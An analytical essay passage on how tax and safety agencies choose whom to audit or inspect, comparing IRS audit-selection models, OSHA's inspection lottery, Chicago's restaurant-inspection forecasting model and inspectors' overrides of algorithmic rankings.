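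Switching the random forest from predicting the chance of underpayment to predicting the amount more than tripled the tax it found. Audit rates then rose almost steadily with income, as they did under the oracle. But the new model also audited more people who had filed correctly or nearly so, about 262,000 a year compared with 39,000 under the classifier. The switch found roughly $32,000 of extra tax for each additional audit of this kind. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much weight the agency gives to the burden on honest taxpayers.

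An agency could keep the classifier but raise the minimum size of error that counts. With a $5,000 threshold, audits selected by the random forest found $6.48 billion but were even more concentrated on people with low incomes. With a $10,000 threshold, they found $10.1 billion and fell almost exclusively on high earners. The no-change rate at that threshold was 64.1%, but the paper counts any audit that finds less than the threshold as no change, so many of these audits may have found smaller errors.

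The simple discriminant model also selected people more often as income rose. It resembles the traditional IRS formula, so that formula probably didn't cause the high audit rate among low earners. When Black and colleagues excluded credit claimants with little or no business income from the 2014 figures, the spike in audits of low earners almost disappeared.

### Fairness constraints on the classifier

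A common response to an unfair model is to keep its objective and add a constraint. Black and colleagues tried this with the random forest classifier, treating each tenth of the income distribution as a group. One constraint, demographic parity, requires the same selection rate in every group. Another, equal true positive rates, requires that people with errors have the same chance of selection in every group. Equalised odds also requires this for people without errors.

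There was some reason to expect the second constraint to move audits up the income scale. If a group contains m people with errors, the agency audits a share β of them, and a share p of its audits in that group find an error, then the number of audits in the group is:

A = βm / p

If β is the same for every group, a group with more errors gets more audits unless p rises by an even larger proportion. Errors become more common as income rises, so audits should usually rise with income too.

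The constraints shifted some audits away from low- and middle-income taxpayers, but they also reduced the tax found from $3.05 billion to $2.75 billion under demographic parity, $0.69 billion under equal true positive rates and $0.53 billion under equalised odds. The no-change rate rose to between 8.0% and 13.6%. The constrained models still selected fewer of the highest earners than the oracle did.

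These models also failed to produce the equality they were built for. The training method enforces each constraint across all of a model's predictions, but the agency audits only the top 0.644%. In the training data, the model built for equal true positive rates flagged between 97.9% and 99.6% of people with errors in every income group. In the test data, the share of people with errors it would have selected for audit ranged from 0.9% in one group to 3.4% in another. Adjusting the cut-off for each group after training often left the audit rates unchanged, because it barely affects the returns with the most confident predictions.

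A more direct approach was to require that audit rates never fall as income rises. This did little harm to performance, with revenue of $3.00 billion and a no-change rate of 4.0%. But the solution met the requirement only minimally. It audited every group from the fourth income decile upwards at the same rate, which put as many audits as possible into the fourth decile, where errors were easiest to predict. Only 1% of its selections matched the oracle's. The regression model, which had no fairness constraint, matched the oracle's distribution across incomes far better and found more than three times as much tax.

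### A fixed budget in dollars

All these comparisons hold the number of audits constant, although some audits cost far more than others. The regression model's selections would have cost $500 million in examiners' time, four times the $125 million a year that Black and colleagues estimate the IRS spent between 2010 and 2014. The researchers reran the comparison with a $125 million limit. In one version, the agency ranks tax returns without considering cost and works down the list until the money runs out. In the other, it ranks them by return on cost, which is the prediction divided by the audit's expected cost.

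| Model | Tax found, cost ignored in ranking | No-change rate | Tax found, ranked by return on cost | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | $2.3 billion | 22% | $18.8 billion | 33% |
| Random forest classifier | $3.7 billion | 4% | $19.0 billion | 29% |
| Random forest regression | $2.2 billion | 30% | $21.1 billion | 35% |
| Oracle | $12.0 billion | 0% | $41.0 billion | 0% |

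When the ranking ignores cost, regression does worse than the classifier because it spends the budget on a few expensive audits. Ranking by return on cost raises far more money under every model, but nearly all the audits then fall on people with low incomes.

Audits of taxpayers in the top tenth by income cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, so they might have to find 41 times as much tax to rank equally on return on cost. This difference matters more than the choice of model, since all the models chose similar groups of taxpayers. Part of the cost difference comes from IRS policy, because the agency checks many low-income returns by mail and sends examiners to meet richer taxpayers. It also treats a failure to reply as an admission, so part of the saving comes from not finding out whether the claim was valid.

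The totals in the right-hand half of the table need some caution. The oracle's $29.4 billion is the most that any selection of 1.125 million returns could find, so the $41.0 billion must come from many more audits. If each cost $23, about what Elzayn and colleagues report for an ordinary audit of an EITC return, $125 million would pay for about 5.4 million audits. The simulation also combines the tax found in random audits with the cost of ordinary ones, so it counts a cheap letter about one item as finding everything that a thorough examination would have uncovered. This probably exaggerates the return most for audits of low earners, since they usually get the letter.

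### What in-person audits bring in over time

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025), a study of the IRS's accounts, finds almost the opposite. It estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile brings in more than $12, against $5 for people below the median. The 2023 working paper gives the same main figures and explains the method behind them.

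The researchers studied about 710,000 in-person audits of returns for 2010 to 2014. The average audit took 28.7 hours of an auditor's time at about $38 an hour, or $1,097. Managers, training, benefits, offices, computers and central administration added $4,811. Appeals, collection and later work brought the full cost to $6,418. The average audit brought in $13,930, adjusted for the delay in payment, or an initial return of $2.17 per dollar spent.

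| Income group | Cost per audit | Initial revenue per audit | Initial return per dollar, average audit | Initial return per dollar, additional audit | Return per dollar including later tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $4,984 | $0.96 | $1.31 | Just over $5 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $6,863 | $14,973 | $2.18 | $2.99 | $12.48 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $95,491 | $6.29 | $8.63 | About $36, if deterrence is as strong as elsewhere |

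An additional audit has a higher return than an average one because about 27% of the cost is fixed and doesn't rise when the IRS conducts more audits. The extra audits could still be less productive if the IRS already examined the most productive tax returns first. To test this, Boning and colleagues examined what happened when the share of tax returns audited fell by 40% between the 2010 and 2014 tax years. If the IRS had dropped its least productive audits, revenue per dollar of auditors' wages should have risen. It barely moved, from $11.00 to $11.20, so the audits that the IRS gave up seem to have been about as productive as those it kept.

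The final column includes deterrence. To estimate it, the researchers used random audits of returns from 2006 to 2014 and paired each audited taxpayer with an unaudited one who had a similar income and return. After the audit, audited taxpayers paid about $300 more a year than their matches throughout the 14 years that the data cover. Discounted at 3% a year, the extra payments came to $3,258, or 3.2 times the $1,026 that the original audit collected. An audit's total revenue is therefore about 4.2 times its initial revenue, which raises a return of $2.99 to about $12.50.

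This multiple is fairly similar across incomes, so deterrence raises the return for every group without changing how the groups rank. But it does make some audits worth doing that otherwise wouldn't be. The average in-person audit of someone in the bottom half of the income distribution loses money on initial revenue alone, but is clearly profitable once later payments are included.

The evidence on deterrence is weakest for the top 1%, where the data are compatible with both later payments worth five times the initial revenue and a large fall in payments. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues reported in 2018 that audits reduced later tax payments in the top fifth. Boning and colleagues attribute that result to a comparison that mixed people who were different numbers of years from selection. People chosen for an unusually high income tend to earn less afterwards, so the mismatch could look like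 an effect of the audit. When Boning and colleagues corrected this, the earlier method also produced positive effects.

The estimates also assume that targeted audits change behaviour in the same proportion as random ones. A check on ordinary in-person audits gave a multiple of about 2.5, which is lower but supports the general finding. None of these figures include general deterrence, where people report more honestly because the IRS audits other people.

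The researchers also counted the burden on taxpayers, using a survey that put it at $3,198 for an average in-person audit. This is about 50 cents for each dollar the IRS spends. If R is the total revenue from an audit, B the burden and C the cost to the IRS, the cost to taxpayers per dollar of net revenue is:

(R + B) / (R − C)

Auditing taxpayers in the 20th to 30th income percentiles raises $4.78 per dollar spent, so taxpayers lose about $1.40 for each dollar the government gains. In the 90th to 99th percentiles, they lose $1.13. A government that cares equally about both groups would therefore raise money at lower cost to taxpayers by auditing the richer group, and the case for doing so is stronger if it cares more about people with low incomes.

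### Why the two studies differ

Most of the disagreement comes from which audits each study includes. Boning and colleagues exclude correspondence audits, which are done by post, from their main analysis because they have a different cost structure and a narrower scope. Among in-person audits, auditing someone in the top 0.1% by income costs about three times as much as auditing someone in the bottom half and brings in 19 times as much. Black and colleagues use the costs of all ordinary audits, including correspondence audits, so the cost ratio can reach 41 to one. The IRS could accept both results. It should generally use an hour of an experienced auditor's time on a rich person's return, but if it has a small sum to spend and can audit by post, auditing people with low incomes gives a higher return on cost.

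The studies also measure revenue and cost differently. In the simulation, revenue is the extra tax an audit identifies, and cost is the examiner's time. Boning and colleagues count the revenue the IRS collected and the full cost of the organisation, of which direct wages are about 20%. This helps explain how the simulation can imply a return of $169 per dollar when Boning and colleagues start from $2.17. The difference in method has less effect on the ranking of income groups, because Boning and colleagues allocate overheads in proportion to wages.

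The simulation omits later payments. Applying the multiple of 3.2 to mail audits wouldn't correct for this, because the multiple comes from thorough examinations. Mail audits can have quite different effects, such as leading eligible people to stop claiming a credit or stop filing. A sound comparison of mail audits with interviews would need the full cost of both and several years of tax records after each.

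Black and colleagues suggest that pressure to maximise return on cost might help explain why the IRS focused on low earners in 2014, since their simulated ranking looks much like the real pattern. The findings on audit cuts make me doubt that the IRS followed this rule across the board, at least for in-person audits. Officials told Boning and colleagues that the agency has no mandate solely to maximise revenue and aims for compliance across the whole population. Political pressure over tax credits, combined with the low cost of mail audits, could produce the same pattern even if nobody chose return on cost as the overall objective.

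### The no-change rate as a test of selection

The official purpose of audits is to promote the highest degree of voluntary compliance, which is a broader goal than any of these rankings captures. According to TIGTA, under IRS policy this requires conducting enough audits in every class of taxpayer to treat all of them equitably, using statistics on the probability of substantial error, and using staff efficiently. Ranking by probability serves part of the second aim and ranking by return on cost serves the third, but neither ensures that every class of taxpayer faces some risk of audit.

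The no-change rate is a poor summary of these aims because it counts a correction of a few hundred dollars the same as one of several million. In the simulation with a fixed number of audits, the model with the best no-change rate before any constraints were applied found the least tax.

The IRS has faced this conflict with a model it began developing around January 2020 to select individual returns for audit. The model flags unusual returns and scores them on the assumption that people who cheat usually report too little income or too many expenses. In a pilot, it would have produced more tax per hour of examination than the existing selection method, but also a higher no-change rate. TIGTA reported in May 2025 that, because of these results, managers had not decided whether to use it.

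A former Treasury secretary had told the IRS not to raise audit rates above historical levels for households earning less than $400,000. Staff said that before using the model, they would also have to resolve how it should comply with this instruction. Because the instruction limits who bears the audits, a model could score higher on dollars per hour and still violate it.

The no-change rate can be hard to interpret while many examinations are still open, as with large partnerships. The IRS used AI to vet 282,884 partnership returns for 2021 and selected 82 for examination, according to CFO Brew's *IRS examines a tiny percentage of large partnership tax returns* (2026). Of the 36 examinations that had closed, 92% ended with no change. That rate may make the selection look worse than it was, because 43 examinations were still open and IRS managers say that those which find nothing tend to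 close sooner. If all 43 led to a change, the rate for these 79 cases would fall to about 42%.

Even a final no-change rate wouldn't show whether the model had selected the wrong returns, because an audit can end without a change when the return is right or when the examiner can't establish what is wrong. These partnerships had average assets of more than $10 billion, and many large partnerships have several layers of other partnerships among their owners. Examiners struggle to trace transactions through the layers to the person who owes the tax. If managers respond to a high no-change rate by choosing simpler returns, the rate will fall, but the most complicated taxpayers will go unaudited.

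### Palantir's tool and the shortage of auditors

The IRS is testing the Selection and Analytic Platform (SNAP), which FindLaw, citing reporting by WIRED, describes as an AI tool meant to identify the highest-value cases for audits. The data company Palantir is working on it under a $1.8 million contract, according to da Costa's *Palantir’s AI Might Be Deciding If Your Taxes Get Audited*. The areas involved include disaster claims, clean energy credits and gift tax returns. The platform predates the contract, as an IRS (2020) privacy assessment listed it as a new system in May 2020. A later IRS assessment describes it as a cloud-based replacement for a fraud-detection system.

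If "highest-value" means the most expected unpaid tax, the simulations suggest that the tool would select more high earners and lead to more audits that find nothing. If it means the most expected tax per dollar of examiners' time, the tool could instead select more people whom the IRS can audit by letter. GAO found that the IRS has no process to ensure that its AI investments contribute to agency-wide goals, so it isn't clear who would check that the chosen definition serves the goal of voluntary compliance.

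The staff shortage makes this choice more important. Klippenstein reports in *You Do Not Hate The IRS Enough* that the agency has lost nearly 30,000 employees and has made AI a top priority in its new budget request. Software can do some of the work of selecting returns, but employees still have to conduct the audits it recommends. TIGTA reports that a model that identifies issues on individual returns let the IRS move 14 employees from screening returns to examining them, which managers expected to produce about $26 million in extra tax assessments a year.

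Losing auditors can also change who gets audited, even if the ranking stays the same, because high-value cases at the top of the list may go unexamined if nobody has the training to handle them. Black and colleagues note that the number of examiners with a particular skill may limit the IRS more tightly than its total budget. Between 2010 and 2019, the IRS lost about 15% of the examiners who audit by mail, but 25% to 40% of those who audit in person. The audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016.

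Recent cuts reversed plans to rebuild this capacity. The IRS had intended to raise the audit rate for partnerships with more than $10 million in assets from 0.1% for 2019 to 1% for 2026, and to nearly triple the rate for the largest corporations. In 2025, TIGTA judged these increases unlikely. Audit revenue fell that year, which is consistent with that judgment, but audits can take years to bring in money, and one year's total is weak evidence of how well the IRS chose its cases. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The IRS Is Missing the Biggest Offenders* reports that the administration has since proposed cutting the enforcement budget by 18%, to $4.1 billion, and that a House bill would cut it further.

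The cuts may also distort the no-change rate. Kiplinger's *Fewer Agents, Fewer Audits* reports that the cuts appear to be increasing the number of audits that close without a change. If overstretched examiners close cases before they can establish an error, the rate will rise even if the selection model is as good as before. A new model trained on those results would be using data that labels some incorrect returns as correct.

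In other cases the IRS has found a likely problem and not followed it up. It wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy, according to WICPA's *IRS watchdog cites resource limits, duplication in partnership audits* (2026). The letters were inquiries rather than audits, so partnerships faced no automatic penalty for not replying. The IRS received no response to 163 letters and rejected the explanations in 182 of the replies. In April 2024 it decided not to examine any of the partnerships, citing limited resources and the approaching legal deadline.

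## Workplace and restaurant inspections

Tax agencies can record the money an audit brings in, which is at least close to what they want, but nobody can record the injuries and illnesses that a safety inspection prevents. A safety agency can rank sites by risk (how many people are likely to get hurt there), by how much harm an inspection would prevent, or by how many violations an inspector would write up. The choice can change which sites are inspected.

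| Workplace | Injuries expected over five years without an inspection | Share an inspection would prevent | Injuries prevented | Violations an inspector would write up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 40 | 5% | 2.0 | 4 |
| Warehouse | 25 | 12% | 3.0 | 2 |
| Bakery | 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 11 |

An agency with time for one visit would choose the foundry if it targeted risk, the warehouse if it targeted harm prevented, and the bakery if it targeted violations. The foundry's injuries might come from heavy work that breaks no rule, while most of the bakery's violations might be missing paperwork. Past case files alone can't show how much harm a visit prevents, because that is a causal effect, like the effect of a tax audit on later payments.

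### Inspections by lottery at OSHA

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the US agency for workplace safety. It has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces and, together with state agencies, can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran the Site-Specific Targeting programme. Each year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about the previous year's injuries. It put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. The figures were about two years old by the time an inspector arrived.

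Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their lists, so they told OSHA's software how many visits they could manage, and it drew that number of workplaces at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used these draws as an experiment. From the lists for 2001 to 2010, they compared 6,977 cases in which the lottery assigned a workplace to inspection with 9,164 in which it did not. Over five years, each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, a fall of 9%. The researchers valued each injury at about $53,500, so an inspection was worth roughly $125,000 to society, about 35 times its cost to OSHA.

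The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. By the end of the fourth year after a list came out, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces that the lottery picked and 28% of those it didn't. A direct comparison of the two groups gives a fall in serious injuries of about 3.5%, which is barely statistically significant at the usual level. The 9% figure is larger because it adjusts for workplaces whose inspection status didn't match the draw.

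Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, gives a more cautious estimate of 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, from an earlier analysis that covered four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance 7% of the time. The estimate is probably too low because it ignores later inspections in the comparison group. Even so, preventing 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000, while an inspection costs OSHA $3,400. Neither calculation includes what employers spend on fixing hazards.

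### Targeting injuries or injuries averted

OSHA can't tell from an average which workplaces benefit most from a visit, so the researchers estimated this with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that groups similar workplaces. Within each group, it compares the workplaces the lottery chose with those it didn't. Because the draw was random, a difference in later injuries is evidence of how inspection affects that kind of workplace. A separate model predicted how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection. Both models used data such as past injuries, industry, size, location and inspection history.

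No one can observe how assignment to inspection changes injuries at a single workplace, because OSHA either assigns it or doesn't. The researchers therefore trained the models on a random half of the lottery cases and used the other half to test whether assignment reduced injuries more in the groups of workplaces that the models ranked highly. They repeated this with 250 different splits of the data, then calculated how many injuries OSHA would have averted by using each ranking to assign the same number of inspections.

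| How OSHA would choose workplaces | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Injury rate two years earlier, with a lottery (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Injuries averaged over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Predicted injuries averted | 2.2 times |

In this case, ranking workplaces by predicted injuries did nearly as well as ranking them by the number of injuries an inspection was predicted to avert, even though targeting risk can send inspectors to places that inspections can't improve. According to Johnson and colleagues, either approach would have produced up to $850 million in social value over the decade. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the same researchers put the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers.

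A little algebra shows why the two rankings can agree. Let Y₀ be the number of injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and r the share of them that an inspection would prevent. The number averted is then:

injuries averted = r × Y₀

If r is the same everywhere, ranking by risk and ranking by benefit give the same order. The orders also mostly match if Y₀ varies much more between workplaces than r does. They differ for a pair of workplaces when the safer one's r is higher by a larger factor than the other's number of injuries. In the made-up example, the foundry has 1.6 times as many injuries as the warehouse, but the warehouse's r is 2.4 times as high, so the warehouse gains more from a visit. The rankings differ most when the most dangerous sites respond least, perhaps because their managers ignore inspectors or because the danger comes from the work itself.

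Even when r varies, an agency may not be able to estimate it well enough to benefit from it. Injuries at uninspected workplaces eventually appear in the records, so a model can learn from them directly, whereas the effects of inspections appear only as differences between groups of workplaces. On the 2007 to 2010 lists, assignment to inspection reduced injuries by 0.79 to 0.97 a year at the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries and by 0.59 to 0.66 at those with the highest estimated effects, depending on which years the researchers used to train the models. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't establish that risk is the better target, but it gives OSHA little reason to prefer the more complicated target.

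Most of the improvement didn't need machine learning. Injury counts at a single workplace vary from year to year, so a list based on one year includes many workplaces that just had bad luck. A four-year average reduces this noise. Conversable Economist points out that regulators could also explain such a rule to employers, which is difficult with a machine-learning model.

Some of the gain may arise because the models predict the number of injuries, while OSHA's lists used the rate per 100 full-time workers. A site with 1,000 workers and five injuries per 100 has 50 injuries, while a site with 50 workers and 15 per 100 has seven or eight. Ranking by number therefore favours large workplaces, even if workers at small ones are in more danger. Large sites may also take longer to inspect, and the comparison holds constant only the number of inspections, not the hours spent on them.

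The result also comes from a fairly narrow group of workplaces. Those on the two lists reported injury rates several times the national average, and nearly all had at least 40 employees. The lottery never included most of the 8 million workplaces, so it is unclear whether risk would work as well as a target across all of them.

### When employers report their own injuries

OSHA took the injury figures from employers, so none of these rules can identify a dangerous workplace that consistently reports few injuries. A model trained on the same reports would rank it low, and the lottery doesn't help because it also measures reported injuries. A University of Pennsylvania researcher, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, argued that targeting by injury rate alone leads OSHA to many firms that fully comply with regulations. Such targeting also misses firms whose rates are low because of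 inaccurate reporting, or whose hazards haven't yet caused serious harm.

Reporting can also distort the estimated effect of inspections. Injuries will seem to rise if a visit prompts an employer to keep better records, or fall if the employer learns that reported injuries attract inspectors. When Johnson and colleagues left out workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the effect of assignment grew slightly, from 3.5% to 4%. They also cite OSHA audits that found little misreporting by employers, although these audits compare the survey with the employer's own log and can't detect an injury that a worker never mentioned.

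The researchers found no sign that employers under-reported injuries to stay just below the cut-offs for the lists. The cut-offs usually changed each year, which made them hard to aim for, and a fixed, public rule might be easier to game. Uninspected workplaces just above a cut-off had no fewer injuries the next year than those just below, even though the chance of an inspection was about 30 percentage points higher above the cut-off. This supports the simulations' assumption that a new targeting rule would not change behaviour at workplaces OSHA doesn't inspect.

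The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2012) found that OSHA's information on the programme's results consisted mainly of output measures, such as inspections completed and citations issued. OSHA was not tracking injuries averted at the time. The agency chose workplaces by risk but judged the programme largely by activity, so a manager who wanted a high citation count would have had a reason to prefer workplaces like the bakery in the example. OSHA updated the programme in 2025, and it still relies on the injury summaries that employers submit, according to *OSHA’s Updated Site-Specific Targeting Program Heightens Inspection Risks for Non-Compliant Sites*.

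### Chicago's restaurant model and its inspectors

Restaurant inspection has no equally good measure of harm. Few people with food poisoning can say for certain which meal caused it, so health departments tend to target violations. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021), by Singh, Shah and colleagues, cites an early study in the Seattle area that found more outbreaks at restaurants with low inspection scores, and another in Miami-Dade County that found no correlation.

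Chicago has about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food establishments. In 2015 the city began using a model to predict which establishments would receive at least one citation for a critical violation, an immediate health hazard such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. The model affects only the timing of routine inspections. The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* describes a test on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014, of which 258 found a critical violation. Inspectors carried out 55% of these 258 inspections in the first half of the period. If they had followed the model's order, they would have carried out 69% in that half and reached restaurants with critical violations about seven days earlier on average.

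*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) examined the published code and data and found that the model's most influential input was the inspector. The city had sorted inspectors into six colour-named groups to protect their identities, and these groups cited critical violations at very different rates.

| Inspector group | Visits with a critical citation | Same rate, only at restaurants that another group also visited | Weight in the model |
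|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 40.6% | 40.2% | +1.555 |
| Blue | 26.5% | 25.2% | +0.950 |
| Orange | 13.6% | 15.1% | +0.202 |
| Green | 9.5% | 9.2% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 5.8% | 6.7% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 2.4% | 2.5% | −1.306 |

The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weights to get the logarithm of the odds. The weights for purple and brown inspectors differ by 2.861, so switching a restaurant from a brown inspector to a purple one multiplies its predicted odds of a critical citation by about 17. A serious or critical violation at the previous visit multiplies those odds by at most about 1.5. In the test period, the model placed all 99 restaurants linked to purple inspectors among the first 234 visits. Inspectors cited 43 of the 99 for a critical violation.

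Accounts differ on which inspector the model uses as an input. Kannan and colleagues describe the one who made the last visit, Singh and colleagues describe the one who will make the next, and the city lists the input as "inspector assigned". A restaurant controls neither. Kannan and colleagues couldn't tell whether purple inspectors were stricter or visited worse restaurants. Singh and colleagues tested this by looking only at restaurants that more than one group had visited, and each group's citation rate (third column of the table) hardly changed. The visits took place at different times and the city didn't assign inspectors at random, but differences between restaurants seem unlikely to explain such a stable gap.

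The inspector matters so much because the model's label is a citation, which depends on both the kitchen and the person who looks at it. Let v be the chance that a restaurant has a critical violation and s the chance that the inspector writes it up. Ignoring mistaken citations, the chance of a citation is:

Pr(citation) = v × s

Suppose one restaurant has a 20% chance of a violation and an inspector who cites 90% of violations, so its chance of a citation is 18%. Another has a 60% chance of a violation but an inspector who cites only 10%, so its chance of a citation is 6%. A model that predicts citations accurately will rank the safer restaurant first for inspection. Even perfect knowledge of future citations would, on average, produce the same ranking, and more citation data wouldn't correct it. This isn't the selective labels problem, because Chicago eventually inspects every restaurant.

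Inspectors have discretion, and some help owners fix a problem on the spot instead of citing it, so a missing citation doesn't always mean a missed hazard. The number of violations an inspector cites can also vary within a day. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports research by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel in which inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day.

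The seven-day gain is also less certain than it sounds. The simulation moved visits to new dates and assumed that inspectors would find the same violations then, but temperature violations in Chicago are more common in summer. It also kept each visit with its original inspector, so the purple group would have had to do most of its work at the start while the brown group waited. Singh and colleagues point out that a real schedule couldn't do this. A manager also considers other information besides the scores when drawing up the schedule, so inspectors don't follow the simulated order.

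Without a comparison group, data from after the launch can't show whether the model helped. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if the model helped inspectors catch problems earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should find fewer critical violations. But the rate of critical violations rose in both routine and complaint inspections after 2015. Better training might have made inspectors stricter, or the mix of restaurants might have changed. A higher citation rate is also an ambiguous goal, since it could mean that inspectors are finding more of the hazards or that kitchens are getting worse.

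### Waiting times across the city

Each group of inspectors works mainly in certain areas, so differences between inspectors affect neighbourhoods unequally. Purple inspectors made no visits in three of the city's nine regions. Singh and colleagues reordered inspections in 16 separate 60-day periods and measured how long inspectors would take to find a critical violation in each region. Under the original schedule, this time was about the same in every region. Under the model's order, it was shorter than average in four regions and longer in five, by at least ten days in two of them. Differences by race and income were small, although the researchers had to assume that a restaurant's customers live nearby.

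Removing the inspector from the model left large regional gaps, because other inputs correlate with who inspects where. Adding fairness constraints during training narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. Keeping the original model and changing how the city used it worked better. If each group of inspectors keeps its own list and uses the scores only to order that list, a strict inspector's restaurants are no longer ranked against a lenient inspector's. This made the gaps between regions much smaller, but violations were found somewhat later on average than under the unrestricted ranking.

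Reordering within groups removes the unfair comparison but does not fix the flaw in the label. If a brown inspector would not write up a critical violation, the kitchen still counts as clean, and the people who eat there get no benefit from the model. Singh and colleagues ask whether cities should also decide which inspector goes where. Sending different inspectors to the same randomly chosen restaurants would help a city measure how much the inspectors differ, which it needs to know before it can correct the label.

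### Customers' complaints and reviews

Several cities have tried using online reviews, a source of evidence independent of inspectors, to choose which restaurants to inspect. In Food Safety News (2019), Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho of Stanford University describe how they tested whether customers' reviews and complaints reflect prejudice. They matched more than 77,000 inspections in New York City with food-poisoning complaints to the city's 311 line, and more than 13,000 inspections around Seattle with 152,000 Yelp reviews. Customers were more likely to complain about Asian restaurants than about others with the same inspection score. A health department that sent inspectors wherever complaints were most common would therefore visit Asian restaurants more often than their scores justify.

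The comparison treats inspection scores as a fair measure of risk, and the Chicago evidence gives some reason to doubt that they are. If inspectors were systematically lenient towards Asian restaurants, customers could be noticing real problems that the scores miss. Altenburger and Ho doubt that customers judge risk better than inspectors, because most of the risk is in the kitchen, which customers usually can't see. People also tend to blame the last meal they ate, although foodborne illness usually takes days to develop. The study measures bias in complaints, and it can't show how many extra inspections any city carried out as a result.

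*Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024), a study of New York restaurants, found that reviews are informative about the aspects of hygiene that customers experience directly but provide little information about others. Reviews can also be more recent than inspection records. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, used a language model to pick out reviews that described safety hazards at restaurants in Santa Clara County, California. Of the eight restaurants they looked at that had closed because of vermin, a score based on past inspections flagged none in advance. A score that also used new reviews flagged seven, on average 117 days before closure.

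Eight closures are far too few to estimate how well the system would work across a county, and it also flagged two of the handful of comparison restaurants. One of the seven successes came from a review about undercooked chicken and illness, which is not evidence that a customer had noticed vermin. Bhat and colleagues usually give a single review less weight until a second one raises a safety concern. This guards against one malicious or mistaken customer, but if many customers share a prejudice, the second review may be wrong for the same reason as the first.

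Chicago has also tried FINDER, a system that uses Google search and location data to find restaurants whose visitors later looked up symptoms of food poisoning. Kannan and colleagues report that inspectors found violations in 52.3% of the inspections it prompted, compared with 22.7% of routine ones. But it led inspectors to only 132 establishments in a period with 9,495 routine inspections, and it can flag a restaurant only after people feel ill. Altenburger and Ho warn that such a system might shift inspections towards wealthier areas.

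### When inspectors override the ranking

A ranking has an effect only if inspectors follow it. In *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) worked with Boston's Inspectional Services Department to compare three ways of choosing restaurants to inspect: the inspectors' own judgment, a simple average of each restaurant's past violations, and a machine-learning model that used past violations and Yelp data. Over four two-week periods, inspectors received lists that mixed the top picks from each method in random order, and they could decide which restaurants to visit. The department didn't tell them that algorithms had chosen some of the restaurants.

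In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a later draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) report that the restaurants the algorithms chose had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors chose. The simple average did nearly as well as the machine-learning model, much as the four-year average did at OSHA. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant the algorithms chose as one they had ranked highly themselves, which eliminated much of the gain.

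Inspectors may have had good reasons to override the recommendations, such as saving travel time or visiting restaurants that were overdue for inspection. The researchers tested whether the overrides helped with either of these, or focused inspections on more serious violations or more popular restaurants, and found little evidence that they did. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), says that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to consider other objectives, but that this did not improve outcomes. The draft suggests that they relied on rules of thumb about which kinds of restaurant have violations. They are less likely to have been favouring owners they knew, since the department moved inspectors to a new neighbourhood every two years.

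The pilot measured violations only at restaurants that inspectors visited, so selective labels could distort the comparison, although the researchers found little evidence that this explains the whole gap. It also did not measure illness or whether a visit made a kitchen safer. An inspector might skip a restaurant with many violations because its owner never changes anything. That decision would look mistaken in this data, but the inspector might be right that a visit would do more good elsewhere. The study can't rule this out because it did not estimate what each visit would prevent.

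For the 2022 draft, the researchers also interviewed 29 inspection departments that together covered 37 US cities. A few departments had piloted algorithms, but all of them had abandoned the algorithms for simpler approaches. Every department gave its inspectors considerable discretion over which places to visit first.

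## Pollution and market inspections when the inspected adapt

Employers in the OSHA study showed no sign of adjusting their injury reports to stay off the inspection lists, perhaps because the cut-offs usually changed each year. Pollution and market inspections can be easier to anticipate. A factory that knows which days or readings the regulator will check can improve those and leave the rest unchanged.

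### Complying, breaking the rule or avoiding detection

Suppose a firm would have to spend C a year to comply with a rule. If it breaks the rule, the agency inspects it with probability p and charges a penalty F. A firm that cares only about its expected costs complies if:

C ≤ pF

By this reasoning, an agency can always get compliance by raising the chance of inspection or the penalty. But if the selection rule is predictable, the firm can instead spend an amount e on avoiding detection, which removes a share g of the risk. The figures in the last column are made up.

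| What the firm does | Expected cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | C | $10,000 |
| Breaks the rule openly | pF | $20,000 |
| Breaks the rule and avoids detection | e + (1 − g)pF | $5,000 |

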